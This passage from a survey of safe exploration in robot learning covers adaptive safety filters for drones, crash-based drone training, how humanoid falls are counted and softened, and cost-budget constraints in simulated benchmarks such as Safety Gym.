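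AL-Sunni and colleagues built a filter that adapts much faster. It uses a control barrier function, a rule that limits how quickly the drone may use up its clearance. In the simplest form, the clearance after each step must be at least a fixed fraction of what it was before, so the drone slows down as it approaches an obstacle. To predict the clearance, the program compared 250,000 possible wind forces with the drone's last three movements and used the one that fitted best. In eight flights past an obstacle with a fan blowing, a real Crazyflie drone with this filter never crossed the safety boundary. When the filter used a fixed model instead, the drone crossed it in six of eight flights. The adaptive filter also coped with a weight swinging on a rope, and with the researchers cutting the rope in flight.

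A filter that adapts can still be unsafe. In the same group's simulation, drones using three older adaptive filters hit obstacles in 3, 8 and 10 of the 26 flights, while drones using the new one hit none and always reached the goal. The new filter's guarantee holds only if its models include one that predicts conditions at least as bad as the real ones, and the filter keeps that model in use. On the real drone, the researchers used only the best-fitting model, which is the least cautious setting.

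Tonkens and colleagues designed a filter for wind that changes from place to place. It measures the present disturbance and assumes that it will keep growing at the fastest rate seen recently. A real Crazyflie drone with this filter flew safely between stacked boxes in all five trials. With a filter that assumed the disturbance would stay the same, the drone crashed in four out of five. However, the researchers simulated the wind by adding errors to the drone's position readings, because real gusts upset such a light drone unevenly.

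All of these methods learn the disturbance from past flight data. In *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (2025), a Crazyflie had to stay 1 m away from a point while a fan blew. The filter had no prior training and learned from the latest 10 seconds of flight, so it had the least data at the start. Hadjiloizou and colleagues note that their method does not cover a person suddenly pushing the drone. A drone that avoids a windy patch also collects no data there, so it cannot detect whether the patch has become safe.

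Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a learner trained behind a perfect filter can eventually do as well as the best safe policy. A perfect filter steps in only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. So in the long run, filtering hurts performance only if the filter forbids too much. But the proof doesn't limit how long learning takes, and a drone's battery and supply of rotors limit how much it can train. The proof also assumes that a perfect filter is already available, which requires knowing how the wind could affect the drone.

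Faster computers make updating more practical. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) computed 74 to 147 updates a second of the set to avoid, using a two-variable model of a vehicle drifting in wind. Fisac and colleagues had needed about two seconds for each update, including the statistical model. The newer program is fast enough to revise the set at every control step, but the set's accuracy is still limited by the accuracy of the disturbance bound used to compute it.

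### Where the obstacles are

A filter also needs the location of the unsafe set. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a real drone flew three times through a course with nine cylinders. It flew straight until it came close enough to a cylinder for the filter to steer it around. The researchers had given the filter the position and radius of every cylinder, and cameras in the room tracked the drone 240 times a second.

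Outside a laboratory, the drone has to find the obstacles itself. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a Crazyflie drone that turned continuously in flight so that its four laser range sensors, each measuring a single distance, could build up a map ten times a second. The drone avoided the obstacles even though the map was sparse and delayed. An obstacle that the lasers missed would not be in the unsafe set.

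Most of these recent flights tested filters on controllers that had stopped learning or never learned. Usually, only the estimate of the wind adapted during flight. According to *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), developers typically train drone controllers before deployment and keep them fixed afterwards.

### 11,500 crashes

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, took the opposite approach and made a drone hit things on purpose. They wanted it to fly indoors using a single camera. Recordings of human pilots were poor training data because pilots avoid obstacles when they can, so the recordings never show what a coming crash looks like. Simulated images differed too much from real, cluttered rooms.

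The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby model with a hull that protects its rotors. It took off, chose a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. It then returned to its starting point and chose another direction, repeating this until a collision left it unable to recover. In 40 hours of flying in 20 indoor environments, the drone collided 11,500 times, about once every 13 seconds.

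The accelerometer recorded the moment of each impact, so nobody had to label the images by hand. Images from the start of a flight became examples of when to keep going, and those just before the impact became examples of when not to. The researchers trained a neural network to tell them apart, then let it steer the drone while they collected more data. The drone now crashed only where the network was wrong, which produced harder examples.

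In tests, the network's output for the whole camera image determined whether the robot flew straight on, and its outputs for the left and right crops determined which way it turned. The table shows the average distance in meters flown before a collision, over five flights in each place. The comparison program estimated depth from the camera image, and the human pilots saw only that image.

| Place | Depth estimation | Trained on crashes | Human pilots |
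|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a glass door | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Corridors with right-angle turns | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |
| Hallway | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |

The drone trained on crashes flew two to nine times as far as the one that estimated depth, and it beat the human pilots in both hallways. It had flown in two of the six places during training (the office floor and the entrance), but the hallways were new. Its largest advantage over depth estimation was at the glass door. Glass makes the nearest obstacle look farther away than it is, and the crash data included collisions with glass.

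A reachability filter could not have replaced these crashes, because it needs a known unsafe set, and this drone had to learn that set from pictures.

### The price of a collision

Gandhi and colleagues justified the crashes on the grounds that the hulls were cheap and easy to replace, so even a catastrophic failure cost almost nothing. That was right for the cases they had in mind. In the same year, Fisac and colleagues, who had other cases in mind, rightly warned that a collision could end the learning process and injure people.

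The damage from a crash depends partly on speed. In the tests, a drone flying in a straight line averaged about 1 m/s before it hit something. The training flights were also straight lines, so their speed was probably similar. Hitting a wall at 1 m/s involves as much energy as a fall from 5 cm. At 4 m/s, the same drone has sixteen times the energy, equivalent to a fall from 82 cm. The drone in the braking example, which just fails to stop in the downdraft, hits the ground at 1.4 m/s, equivalent to a fall from 10 cm. If the unsafe set contains every height of zero or less, all of these impacts count as the same event.

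*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) considers robots for which failure is undesired but not catastrophic. A failed trial often ends early and leaves little usable data, so the method uses only the fact that the trial failed. For the crashing drone, by contrast, the valuable images were the last ones before impact.

Designers can reduce damage by counting a crash before the drone hits anything. In *NAVREN-RL* (2018), a drone learned from these "virtual crashes". When an action led to one, the episode ended and the drone backed away until it had enough room to start again. This lets the drone learn from a bad action without being damaged, but the program has to judge the distance correctly.

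Hardware can also reduce the damage from collisions. *HoLoArm* (2026) presents a drone with arms that deform on impact, arguing that collisions remain a basic part of real operations, and notes that some drones use touch to navigate. *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) describes a drone that deliberately makes gentle contact with its surroundings and measures that contact with a light sensor module. A rule against all contact would forbid the touches this drone uses to detect glass.

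The cost argument for the 11,500 crashes considers only the drone, so it holds only where nobody is in the way. In eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, *§ 107.9 Safety event reporting* requires the pilot of a small drone to report any serious injury, any loss of consciousness, and damage to property that would cost more than $500 to repair or replace. The rule excludes damage to the drone itself, so a laboratory that wrecks only its own drone has nothing to report. By contrast, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found that researchers on safe learning have mostly worried about the learner itself.

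## Walking robots: falls, damage and the need for a human reset

Gandhi and colleagues could let their drone collide 11,500 times because it was cheap to repair. In *SafeFall* (2025), Meng, Liu and colleagues write that a full-size humanoid robot weighs 30 to 80 kg and that a single uncontrolled fall can wreck it. Researchers working on walking robots therefore usually treat a fall as the event to avoid. A program needs a rule for what counts as a fall, and researchers have used several.

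One rule counts a fall when the robot's trunk tilts too far or sinks too low. Another counts a fall when any part of the body other than the feet touches the ground. A third counts a fall only when a person has to lift the robot. The table applies these rules to four invented incidents, with a tilt limit of 45°.

| Incident | Tilt limit | Contact rule | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans 50° and catches itself with a quick step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
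| Drops to one knee, trunk upright, and rises | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falls flat and stands up unaided | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Falls into a corner and cannot get up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The tilt limit and the contact rule count the same number of events but pick out different incidents. A researcher who counted only the times a person had to help the robot would report a third as many events.

Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, chose between such rules for humanoids that do flips. Their robots learn by imitating recorded human motion, and a training episode ends as soon as the robot strays too far from the recording. They judged safety by the contact rule rather than by counting these early endings, because the robot often survives such deviations and stopping the episode hides whether it would have fallen.

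The number of falls counted also depends on when counting starts. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a learner with a backup policy. A simulated four-legged robot fell 17,723 times while training the backup policy, in about 28 hours of simulated time, or about once every six seconds. A count that started with the main task would exclude all of these falls. For another simulated robot, the 168 "falls" the paper reports are episodes that ended early.

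### Being able to go back

Counting only human help treats a fall as serious if the robot cannot undo it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this idea into a definition. Most exploration algorithms with performance guarantees assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. A robot that breaks its leg violates this assumption. Moldovan and Abbeel call an exploration policy δ-safe if

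P(the robot reaches s₀ again) ≥ δ

when it explores until a recall time T and then switches to the best available return policy. Here s₀ is the home state, and the probability covers both bad luck and the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings. With δ = 0.98, the robot may have up to a 2% chance of being stranded when someone recalls it.

The definition applies to whole policies because a list of forbidden states is not always enough. Suppose that each time a robot crosses a wet patch of floor, it has a 1% chance of falling and being unable to get up. Crossing twice leaves a 98.01% chance of return, which meets the requirement, but a third crossing lowers the chance to 97.03%, which does not. A designer with only a list would have to forbid the patch or allow unlimited crossings. Moldovan and Abbeel also criticize the turbine method of Hans and colleagues because it relies on the best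 estimate of what an action does and does not account for how uncertain that estimate is.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an exact answer can take impractically long to compute. The researchers therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a real height map of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so a crater could trap it without damaging it. Ordinary exploration soon ended in a crater, after reducing the uncertainty in the rover's map by 3,214 units of entropy. Setting δ to 0.98 more than doubled the reduction, to 7,680. Setting it to 0.70, which accepts a larger risk of being stranded, raised the reduction to 35,975.

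A robot that breaks its camera in a fall may still be able to walk home, so avoiding damage and avoiding getting stuck are separate requirements. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) imposes both on a simulated Mars rover. The rover must not attempt slopes above 30°, which could damage it, or enter places it cannot safely leave.

In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues train two policies that take turns controlling the robot. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to restore the starting state, which for a walking robot means standing upright near where it began. Before each forward action, the program estimates Q_reset(s, a), the value of trying to reset after taking action a in state s. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability that the reset will work. If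 the estimate is below a threshold, the program makes an early abort, cancelling the action and switching to the reset policy. A person resets the robot only after the reset policy has failed N times in a row.

In simulation, a two-legged runner on top of a cliff needed about a tenth as many human resets as it did with the usual method of resetting after every episode. It also ended up running better, because it no longer spent its practice time stuck at the bottom. With N = 1, a simulated arm pushing a puck needed 64% fewer human resets than usual. Letting the arm keep trying for longer, with N = 4, cut the remaining resets by another factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter. The number of states counted as "irreversible" therefore depends partly on how long the researchers let the robot keep trying.

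Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their learner cannot avoid a danger until it has encountered that danger or a similar one. They also treat all human resets as equally bad, as with a yes-or-no cost signal.

### Room for safe action

A robot may be unable to return to an earlier state but still able to avoid failure. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship hovering above a planet. The ship has five possible positions, numbered downwards, and position 5 is a crash. At each step it can fall freely or fire its thrusters at one of two strengths. Gravity is stronger near the ground. At position 4 the ship is still in the air but can no longer avoid crashing. At position 3 it can never climb back up, but one of the three actions lets it hover forever. A rule against crashing would therefore allow position 3, while a rule that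 the ship must always be able to return to position 1 would forbid it.

Heim and colleagues score each state by Λ(s), the number of actions that still leave a way to avoid failure forever. Position 3 has a score of 1 and position 4 a score of 0. If the actions form a continuous range, such as all possible leg angles, Λ is the size of the safe part of that range. An action's score, Λ_Q(s, a), is the Λ of the state it leads to. For drones, the function V gave the clearance that remained under the best possible control, whereas Λ measures how precise the control has to be. When Λ is small, a slightly wrong leg angle makes a fall unavoidable.

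The robot does not need a model of its own physics to learn these scores. After each action, it updates its estimate:

Λ_Q(s, a) ← 0 if the robot fails, otherwise Λ(s′)

An action that causes a fall scores 0. Once every action in a state scores 0, the state itself scores 0, and so do the actions that lead to it. A statistical model estimates the scores of actions that the robot has not tried. The program uses an optimistic estimate of what is safe to compute the scores, so that it doesn't rule out good actions too early, and a cautious estimate to choose what to try next.

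The researchers tested the method on a simulated runner, an 80 kg mass on a springy leg. The program chose the leg's landing angle once per stride. Failures included falling and reversing direction, although reversing would do no damage. After 500 strides, the program had found most of the safe region and had failed about 40 times (8% of strides). They recommend the method for robots whose failures are costly but not critical, such as small and medium-sized legged robots.

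### Falls and resets on real robots

Resets can add a lot of time to experiments on real robots. In *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2020), a four-legged robot learned to walk forwards in about 130 episodes. It practiced for about 40 minutes, but the whole experiment, including resets, took about two hours.

According to Google Research's *Exploring Nature-Inspired Robot Agility*, a person may have to intervene when a robot falls and damages itself or leaves the training area. Google's researchers worked on both problems in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020). They trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk forwards and backwards in an area of 5 by 2 meters. Because it practiced both directions, it could often walk back by itself. Two of the three training runs needed no human help, and the third needed two resets because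 the robot got stuck in a corner. Earlier work had needed hundreds of interventions in a single run. These figures count human interventions, so they exclude falls from which the robot recovered by itself.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a backup policy reduced the learning robot's falls in simulation by 48.6% on average over four tasks. A real four-legged robot trained with the same method improved its energy efficiency by 34% and placed its feet 40.9% closer together in a "catwalk" gait. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) reduced the training time for walking to 20 minutes.

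Humanoids are harder to train because two legs are less stable than four. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) taught two simulated humanoids to walk with 12 to 14 minutes of practice each. Every run used one simulated robot, to stay close to what a laboratory could do with a real one. The robots fell about 440 times per run on average. The method's two main components are stiffer joints and the reuse of each experience in mirror image. Without them, the average was over 2,000 falls, and the robot learned to walk within 83 minutes in only half of the runs. Across all successful runs, 99% of the falls happened before the robot could walk, so faster learning also meant fewer falls.

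Even the better figure amounts to a fall about every two seconds of practice, which would be hard to accept on real hardware. If a person needed one minute to put the robot back on its feet, 13 minutes of practice would require more than seven hours of resets. Bohlinger and Peters plan to move to real robots, where the motion sensor will be less accurate than in the simulator.

The reward also includes only a small penalty for the fall itself. The penalty is 2 points, while a robot that holds the right speed earns up to 5 points per second, so a fall cancels 0.4 seconds of good walking. Most of the lost reward comes from the episode ending early. A robot that falls halfway through a 12-second episode loses the chance to earn another 30 points for holding its speed. A fall therefore counts mainly as task failure, and the reward has no separate term for how hard the robot hits the ground.

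### Some falls are worse than others

Judging controllers by how often the robot falls can favor the wrong one. Ju and colleagues tested several controllers on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that attempted front flips under random disturbances. If a flip goes wrong, an "abort" policy can try to land the robot on its feet, or a "protective fall" policy can accept the fall and shield the head and hands. At every time step, learned predictors estimate whether the robot can continue the flip for the next second without falling and, if not, whether it can still abort.

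| Backup policies | Completed flips | Falls | Head hits the ground | Mean peak head force per fall | Mean peak head force per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% | 955 N | 362 N |
| Abort only | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 1,076 N | 80 N |
| Protective fall only | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% | 22 N | 9 N |
| Both | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% | 29 N | 8 N |

The last column multiplies the share of falls by the mean force per fall. The controller with only the abort policy falls clearly the least often, but it does worst on blows to the head among the three with a backup. This is because when an abort fails, the robot lands in whatever position it is in. The controller with only the protective policy falls more often than one with no backup, but it almost always protects the head.

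Ju and colleagues also tried the turbine designers' approach of combining performance and damage in one reward. When trained from scratch, the policy avoided turning upside down or did not flip at all. When they started from a policy that could already flip, the robot still hit its head in 24.0% of attempts.

To grade how bad a fall is, the designer has to decide which parts of the robot matter. People protect the head first and may sacrifice an arm or a leg. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that these priorities do not carry over to a commercial robot, since a broken wrist or knee also puts it out of service until someone repairs it.

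Meng and colleagues nevertheless gave some parts far more weight than others, based on replacement cost and importance. In their reward, contact force on the head or hands has a weight of 1,000, on the shins or shoulders 1, and on the torso, thighs or elbows 0.5. A force of 100 newtons on the head therefore counts as much as 200,000 newtons on the torso, which almost bans the robot from touching the ground with its head. In *Robot Crash Course* (2025), a paper from Disney Research, Strauch, Müller and colleagues set milder weights after seeing which parts of their robot broke most often. The head has a weight of 4, the shoulders 3, the elbows 2, and the pelvis and legs 1.

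These weights change how the robots fall. Meng and colleagues' robot learned to brace with its elbows, flip its hands upwards and twist its waist by 180 degrees, which no person can do. In simulation, their policy reduced the mean peak contact force from 4,036 to 1,279 newtons, or by 68.3%, compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls. The reduction was 59% compared with a robot that lets its joints go soft, a common precaution. A protected part hit the ground in 56% of falls with soft joints and 0.7% with the learned policy.

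On a real G1, the researchers used motion-capture data to estimate peak impulse (force multiplied by time) over 100 milliseconds, rather than peak force. The impulse was 286.1 newton-seconds, 22.1% lower than the 367.1 recorded with soft joints. This is good evidence that the method works outside the simulator, but it does not confirm the larger reduction in peak force, because a blow with a lower peak force can deliver much the same impulse if it lasts longer.

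Other results on real robots are also encouraging but rest on few trials. Strauch and colleagues repeatedly pushed over a 16.2 kg robot with a stick and found no noticeable damage. Ju and colleagues triggered the backup policies by hand while a LimX Oli humanoid did side flips. The abort policy restored a stable stance in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective fall kept the head and hands safe in 12 of 16. All these policies learned to fall in simulation, so the real robots had to fall only for testing.

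Padding can make a fall less severe without changing how the robot moves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that stays soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. One or two dynamic falls without the padding cracked the housing, damaged circuit boards or jammed motors, while the padded robot went through more than thirty falls in a row without visible damage. The median impact pressure on the robot, measured with film that changes color under pressure, dropped from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals. Counting falls instead of damage would give the padded robot a far worse record, because it kept working and could fall again.

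### If the robot gets up again

Some robots now recover from a fall by themselves. In *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026), researchers kicked over a real two-legged wheeled robot on a lawn, and it stood up and kept moving. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) presents a single vision-based policy that both softens the fall and gets the robot back up. In *Stand, Walk, Navigate* (2025), a simulated four-legged wheeled robot got up in up to 93.4% of trials on flat ground and an average of 90.0% on irregular ground.

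Under Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, a fall that the robot recovers from within a second is harmless as long as the robot can still return to where it started. This is mostly reasonable for a small robot alone in a laboratory, and it lets the robot practice movements that a strict ban on falling would rule out.

But a robot that stands back up after a fall has not fully returned to its earlier state. Wang and colleagues dropped unprotected robot joints onto concrete from a height of 1 m. The joints failed after about twenty drops, so the earlier drops must have damaged them without stopping them from working. Someone counting only resets would have recorded nothing until the joints broke. As with slow wear in the turbine, the definition covers this damage only if the state includes it.

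Resetting a robot also takes human effort. If a humanoid could get up after 93.4% of the 440 falls in *STRIDE*, a person would still have to lift it 29 times. Laboratories would learn more from separate figures for falls, damage and human resets than from any one of them alone.

### A heavy robot near a person

When someone is standing next to the robot, whether a fall is reversible no longer depends only on the robot. If the center of mass of a 42 kg humanoid drops by 70 cm, the fall releases about 290 joules. A 16 kg robot whose center of mass drops by 35 cm releases about 55 joules. The larger robot may break the person's wrist and get up undamaged, and that fall is irreversible even though the robot recovered.

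The rewards for protective falling do not account for landing on a person. Meng and colleagues' reward and the Disney team's weights apply only to the robot's own parts, so landing on a person would score better than landing on concrete, because a body is softer. The policies trained on bare ground, so they have not learned to fall toward people. Meng and colleagues' policy also uses only motion and joint sensors, which cannot detect a bystander. It therefore cannot aim for one, but it also cannot avoid one when the robot throws out an arm or twists its waist to protect its head.

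Switching the robot off may not help either. A robot arm can usually stop by cutting its motor power and locking its brakes, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, which is why Wang and colleagues included power loss among their causes of falls. An emergency stop can therefore cause the event it is meant to prevent. Ju and colleagues suggest using their system to handle stop requests from an operator or a workspace monitor, so that the robot tries to end up standing and falls only if it has to.

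Padding reduces the danger to both the robot and whatever it hits. On Wang and colleagues' humanoid, padding lowered the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals when the robot's arm struck a punching bag, and from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals on the floor when the robot fell on its torso. The punching bag test doesn't establish whether a person would be injured. Judging that would require limits on contact force like those for robot arms.

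Designers could instead specify an earlier event, such as a person coming closer to the robot than its height, where it could fall on them. The robot could respond by slowing down or crouching before it lost its balance. That rule might be practical in a warehouse aisle, but in a small kitchen the robot would break it almost every time it handed someone a plate.

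## Simulated benchmark robots: counting events against a budget

A simulated robot can hit a pillar repeatedly without needing repairs, so researchers compare safe learning methods mostly on simulated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that anyone can run. The benchmark's program determines whether an undesired event has happened, so researchers don't have to debate tilt limits or knees on the ground afterwards. The benchmark's designers still have to choose how many events to allow, and since 2019 they have usually used a cost budget.

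### Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym, the benchmark that made this approach standard, in November 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes three robots that move around a cluttered floor. Point can turn and drive forwards or backwards, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has to reach a marked spot, press the right button or push a box to a marked spot. Each time it succeeds, the program picks a new target, until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

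The robot has to avoid danger zones (circles on the floor that it can drive through), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The program rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so the robot cannot memorize a safe route.

Safety Gym uses the yes-or-no cost signal, which researchers also use on real robot arms. It counts steps rather than events, so a robot that sits in a danger zone for 25 steps has the same cost, 25, as one that knocks into 25 vases for one step each. The easier version of the first task includes a vase that the robot can hit without adding to its cost.

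### Reward and cost kept apart

Ray and colleagues proposed that the whole field adopt the constrained Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with a cost c at each step and a budget d. The learner has to find a policy that solves

maximize E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where T is the last step and E is the average over many episodes. They set d = 25 in all their experiments, so a robot could meet the constraint and still spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe.

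Unlike with the turbine, no amount of reward makes up for going over budget. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving may earn the most. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

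Algorithms that do this are called Lagrangian methods. The learner maximizes its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is the fine. After each batch of episodes, the program updates the fine:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

Here η is a small positive number. With d = 25, an average cost of 60 raises the fine and an average cost of 20 lowers it. So if unsafe shortcuts increase reward, the learner tends to use its whole budget.

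In the 2019 tests, the Lagrangian version of PPO, a common learning algorithm, almost met the budget. Compared with ordinary PPO, which ignored costs, it exceeded the budget by 2.6% as much and earned 24% as much reward, averaged over 18 tasks. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm designed to stay within the budget at every update, earned 78% as much reward as ordinary PPO but exceeded the budget by 59% as much. Doggo learned to walk well when costs didn't matter, but with Lagrangian PPO it earned almost no reward.

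### Two policies with the same average

A budget on the average cost only loosely limits the cost of any single episode. Suppose one policy has a cost of exactly 25 in every episode.

A second, erratic policy has no cost in 39 out of 40 episodes, but in the other episode the robot gets stuck in a danger zone and accumulates a cost of 1,000. Its average cost is 1,000/40 = 25 per episode, so both policies satisfy the constraint.

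Ray and colleagues list three other kinds of constraint that can separate such policies.

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level C: P(c₀ + … + c_T ≥ C) ≤ δ. With C = 1, it limits the probability that any event occurs.

A per-state constraint requires the expected cost of the next action to stay below a limit in every state, so low costs in other states cannot offset a high cost in a dangerous one.

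A limit on the conditional value at risk caps the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 5%. In 40 episodes of the erratic policy, the worst 5% are two episodes, one with a cost of 1,000 and one with no cost, so their average is 500.

| Requirement | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 25, passes | 25, passes |
| Probability of any event at most 5% | 100%, fails | 2.5%, passes |
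| Probability of a cost of 100 or more at most 1% | 0%, passes | 2.5%, fails |
| Chance of a cost at most 5% in every state | 2.5%, passes | 100% when stuck, fails |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes at most 25 | 25, passes | 500, fails |

The fourth row assumes that the steady policy's unsafe steps are equally likely in every state. If they all happened in one doorway, the steady policy would fail there too.

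Which policy is better depends on how the harm builds up. If the first touch breaks a vase and further touches do no more damage, the erratic policy breaks one vase in forty episodes, while the steady policy breaks at least one in every episode. If the danger zone is a hot surface that the robot can cross briefly but not stand on, the steady policy may do no damage, and the erratic policy destroys the robot.

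A limit that applies at every step can still involve averaging. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study a "stepwise" constraint on the expected cost at a given step, averaged over episodes. At step 500, for example, the erratic policy has an expected cost of 0.025 because the robot is stuck in one episode out of forty. The steady policy, whose unsafe steps occur at random moments, has the same expected cost, so this constraint does not distinguish between the two policies.

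### Safe at the end or safe throughout

A policy can meet the budget at the end of training even if it behaved very unsafely earlier. Lagrangian methods raise the penalty only after the robot has exceeded the budget, so the robot learns to be careful by committing violations. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore classes them as methods that do not avoid violations before they occur.

Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps each, in about 333 batches of 30 episodes. Suppose a robot averages 60 unsafe steps per episode for the first 100 batches and 20 after that. The final policy is within the budget of 25 per episode, but the robot took 100 × 30 × 60 = 180,000 unsafe steps before the first batch that met the budget.

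To capture this, Ray and colleagues recommended also reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. A budget of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a rate of 0.025. The run above has a rate of 0.032, so it fails. If training continues at 20 per episode until the run is three times as long, the rate drops to 0.024 and the run passes, even though it includes the same early violations. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run can offset a bad start in this way. Even a run that meets the budget in every episode may include 250,000 unsafe steps.

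Many later benchmark studies leave out training and look only at the reward and cost of the final policy, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes. That is a reasonable test for a policy that learns in simulation and then stops learning, but it doesn't test safe exploration.

### Benchmarks since 2019

Several groups have extended or replaced Safety Gym. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers compare reinforcement learning with traditional control methods under disturbances to the robot's commands, sensor readings and inertia. *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym's code. The main successor is *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which includes navigation tasks and tasks with speed limits.

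*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs its simulation on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. Its eight tasks also cover more kinds of undesired events. A robot may incur a cost for going too fast, rising too high, leaving a permitted area or touching the ground with the wrong limb. In one task, a spider-like robot has to keep certain legs in the air, with one more leg at each level of difficulty. Some costs increase as the robot goes deeper into a danger zone.

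None of the seven safe learning methods tested, each for 500 million steps per run, was best across all the tasks. Learning safely from camera images remained largely unsolved. The budget was still 25, even though a step over the speed limit and a step inside a danger zone are different kinds of events.

Tomilin and colleagues averaged each final policy's cost over 128 episodes, which is enough to measure a steady policy but too few for an erratic one. In 1,000-step episodes, the erratic policy from the table passes such a test if it has three or fewer bad episodes, since three give an average cost of 3,000/128 = 23.4, which is within the budget. This happens about 60% of the time, so whether the benchmark labels the policy safe depends mostly on luck. If a policy has a bad episode only once in a thousand, the test has an 88% chance of including none.

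### Handing over before the budget runs out

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method designed to stay within the budget throughout learning. It starts with a backup policy that is safe but not very good, trained in an imperfect simulator or on recorded data.

Before each action, the program computes

Φ = cost so far + predicted cost if the robot takes this action and the backup policy does the rest

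If Φ is below d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 25 and the robot has already used 18. It can take an action with a predicted further cost of 5, but not one with a predicted further cost of 8. The turbine's safety function was similar, but it was based on the worst single step to come instead of the sum of the costs.

The prediction is deliberately pessimistic. Several neural networks predict the robot's next state, and the program adds to the predicted cost wherever they disagree. The learner practices in this learned model, where reckless actions do no damage. A practice episode ends as soon as the backup policy would have taken over, and the learner receives only a cautious estimate of the reward the backup policy would have earned. This encourages it to find good routes that don't need the backup. The learner also gets a bonus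 for going where the networks disagree, which brings in data where the model is weakest.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. The proof assumes that:

- random disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve;
- the robot's motion, the reward and the cost change smoothly, with known limits on how fast;
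- the robot's motion follows a function of limited complexity, with a known bound;
- the backup policy is safe in every model that fits what the researchers know at the start.

The proof depends heavily on the last assumption, which requires someone to obtain a safe policy before safe learning can begin. The smoothness assumption conflicts with the way most benchmarks count events. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a danger zone is not smooth in the required sense, so the proof does not strictly cover Safety Gym's tasks, although the method did well on them. The proof also discounts later costs, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as a collision at the start.

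The researchers then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tire obstacles, with the car choosing 60 actions a second. Hitting an obstacle added the car's kinetic energy to the total counted against the budget, so faster collisions added more. Each step outside the permitted area added 1. Over five runs, the car eventually earned about twice as much reward as the backup policy, and the average total stayed within the budget throughout learning. In a second experiment, the backup policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the budget. These are good results for a fast machine with delayed controls, but they are averages over five runs, so they don't show how bad the worst single episode was.

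### One policy, several possible cars

SOOPER adds a safety margin to a single prediction. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead samples several models of how the car might behave and accepts a policy only if it stays within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. If the car skids into the tires in one of these models, the policy is not used on the real car.

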